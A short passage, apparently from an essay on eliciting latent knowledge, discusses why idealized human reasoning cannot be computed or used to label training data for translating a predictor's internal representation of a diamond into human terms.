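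Perfect reasoning also preserves people's starting assumptions. If they assign zero probability to the way the predictor actually represents the diamond, no amount of evidence from its activations will lead them to the right translation. Demski concedes that people who don't much trust human reasoning will find little reassurance in his argument.

Nobody can compute *P*_H(*X* | *T*), so developers can't use it to label a training set. They could describe the amplified humans in a prompt, as Harris and colleagues describe their ideal evaluator. They would then have to check whether the model answers as those humans would or as more ordinary judges would, which they could do only on questions whose answers they already knew.
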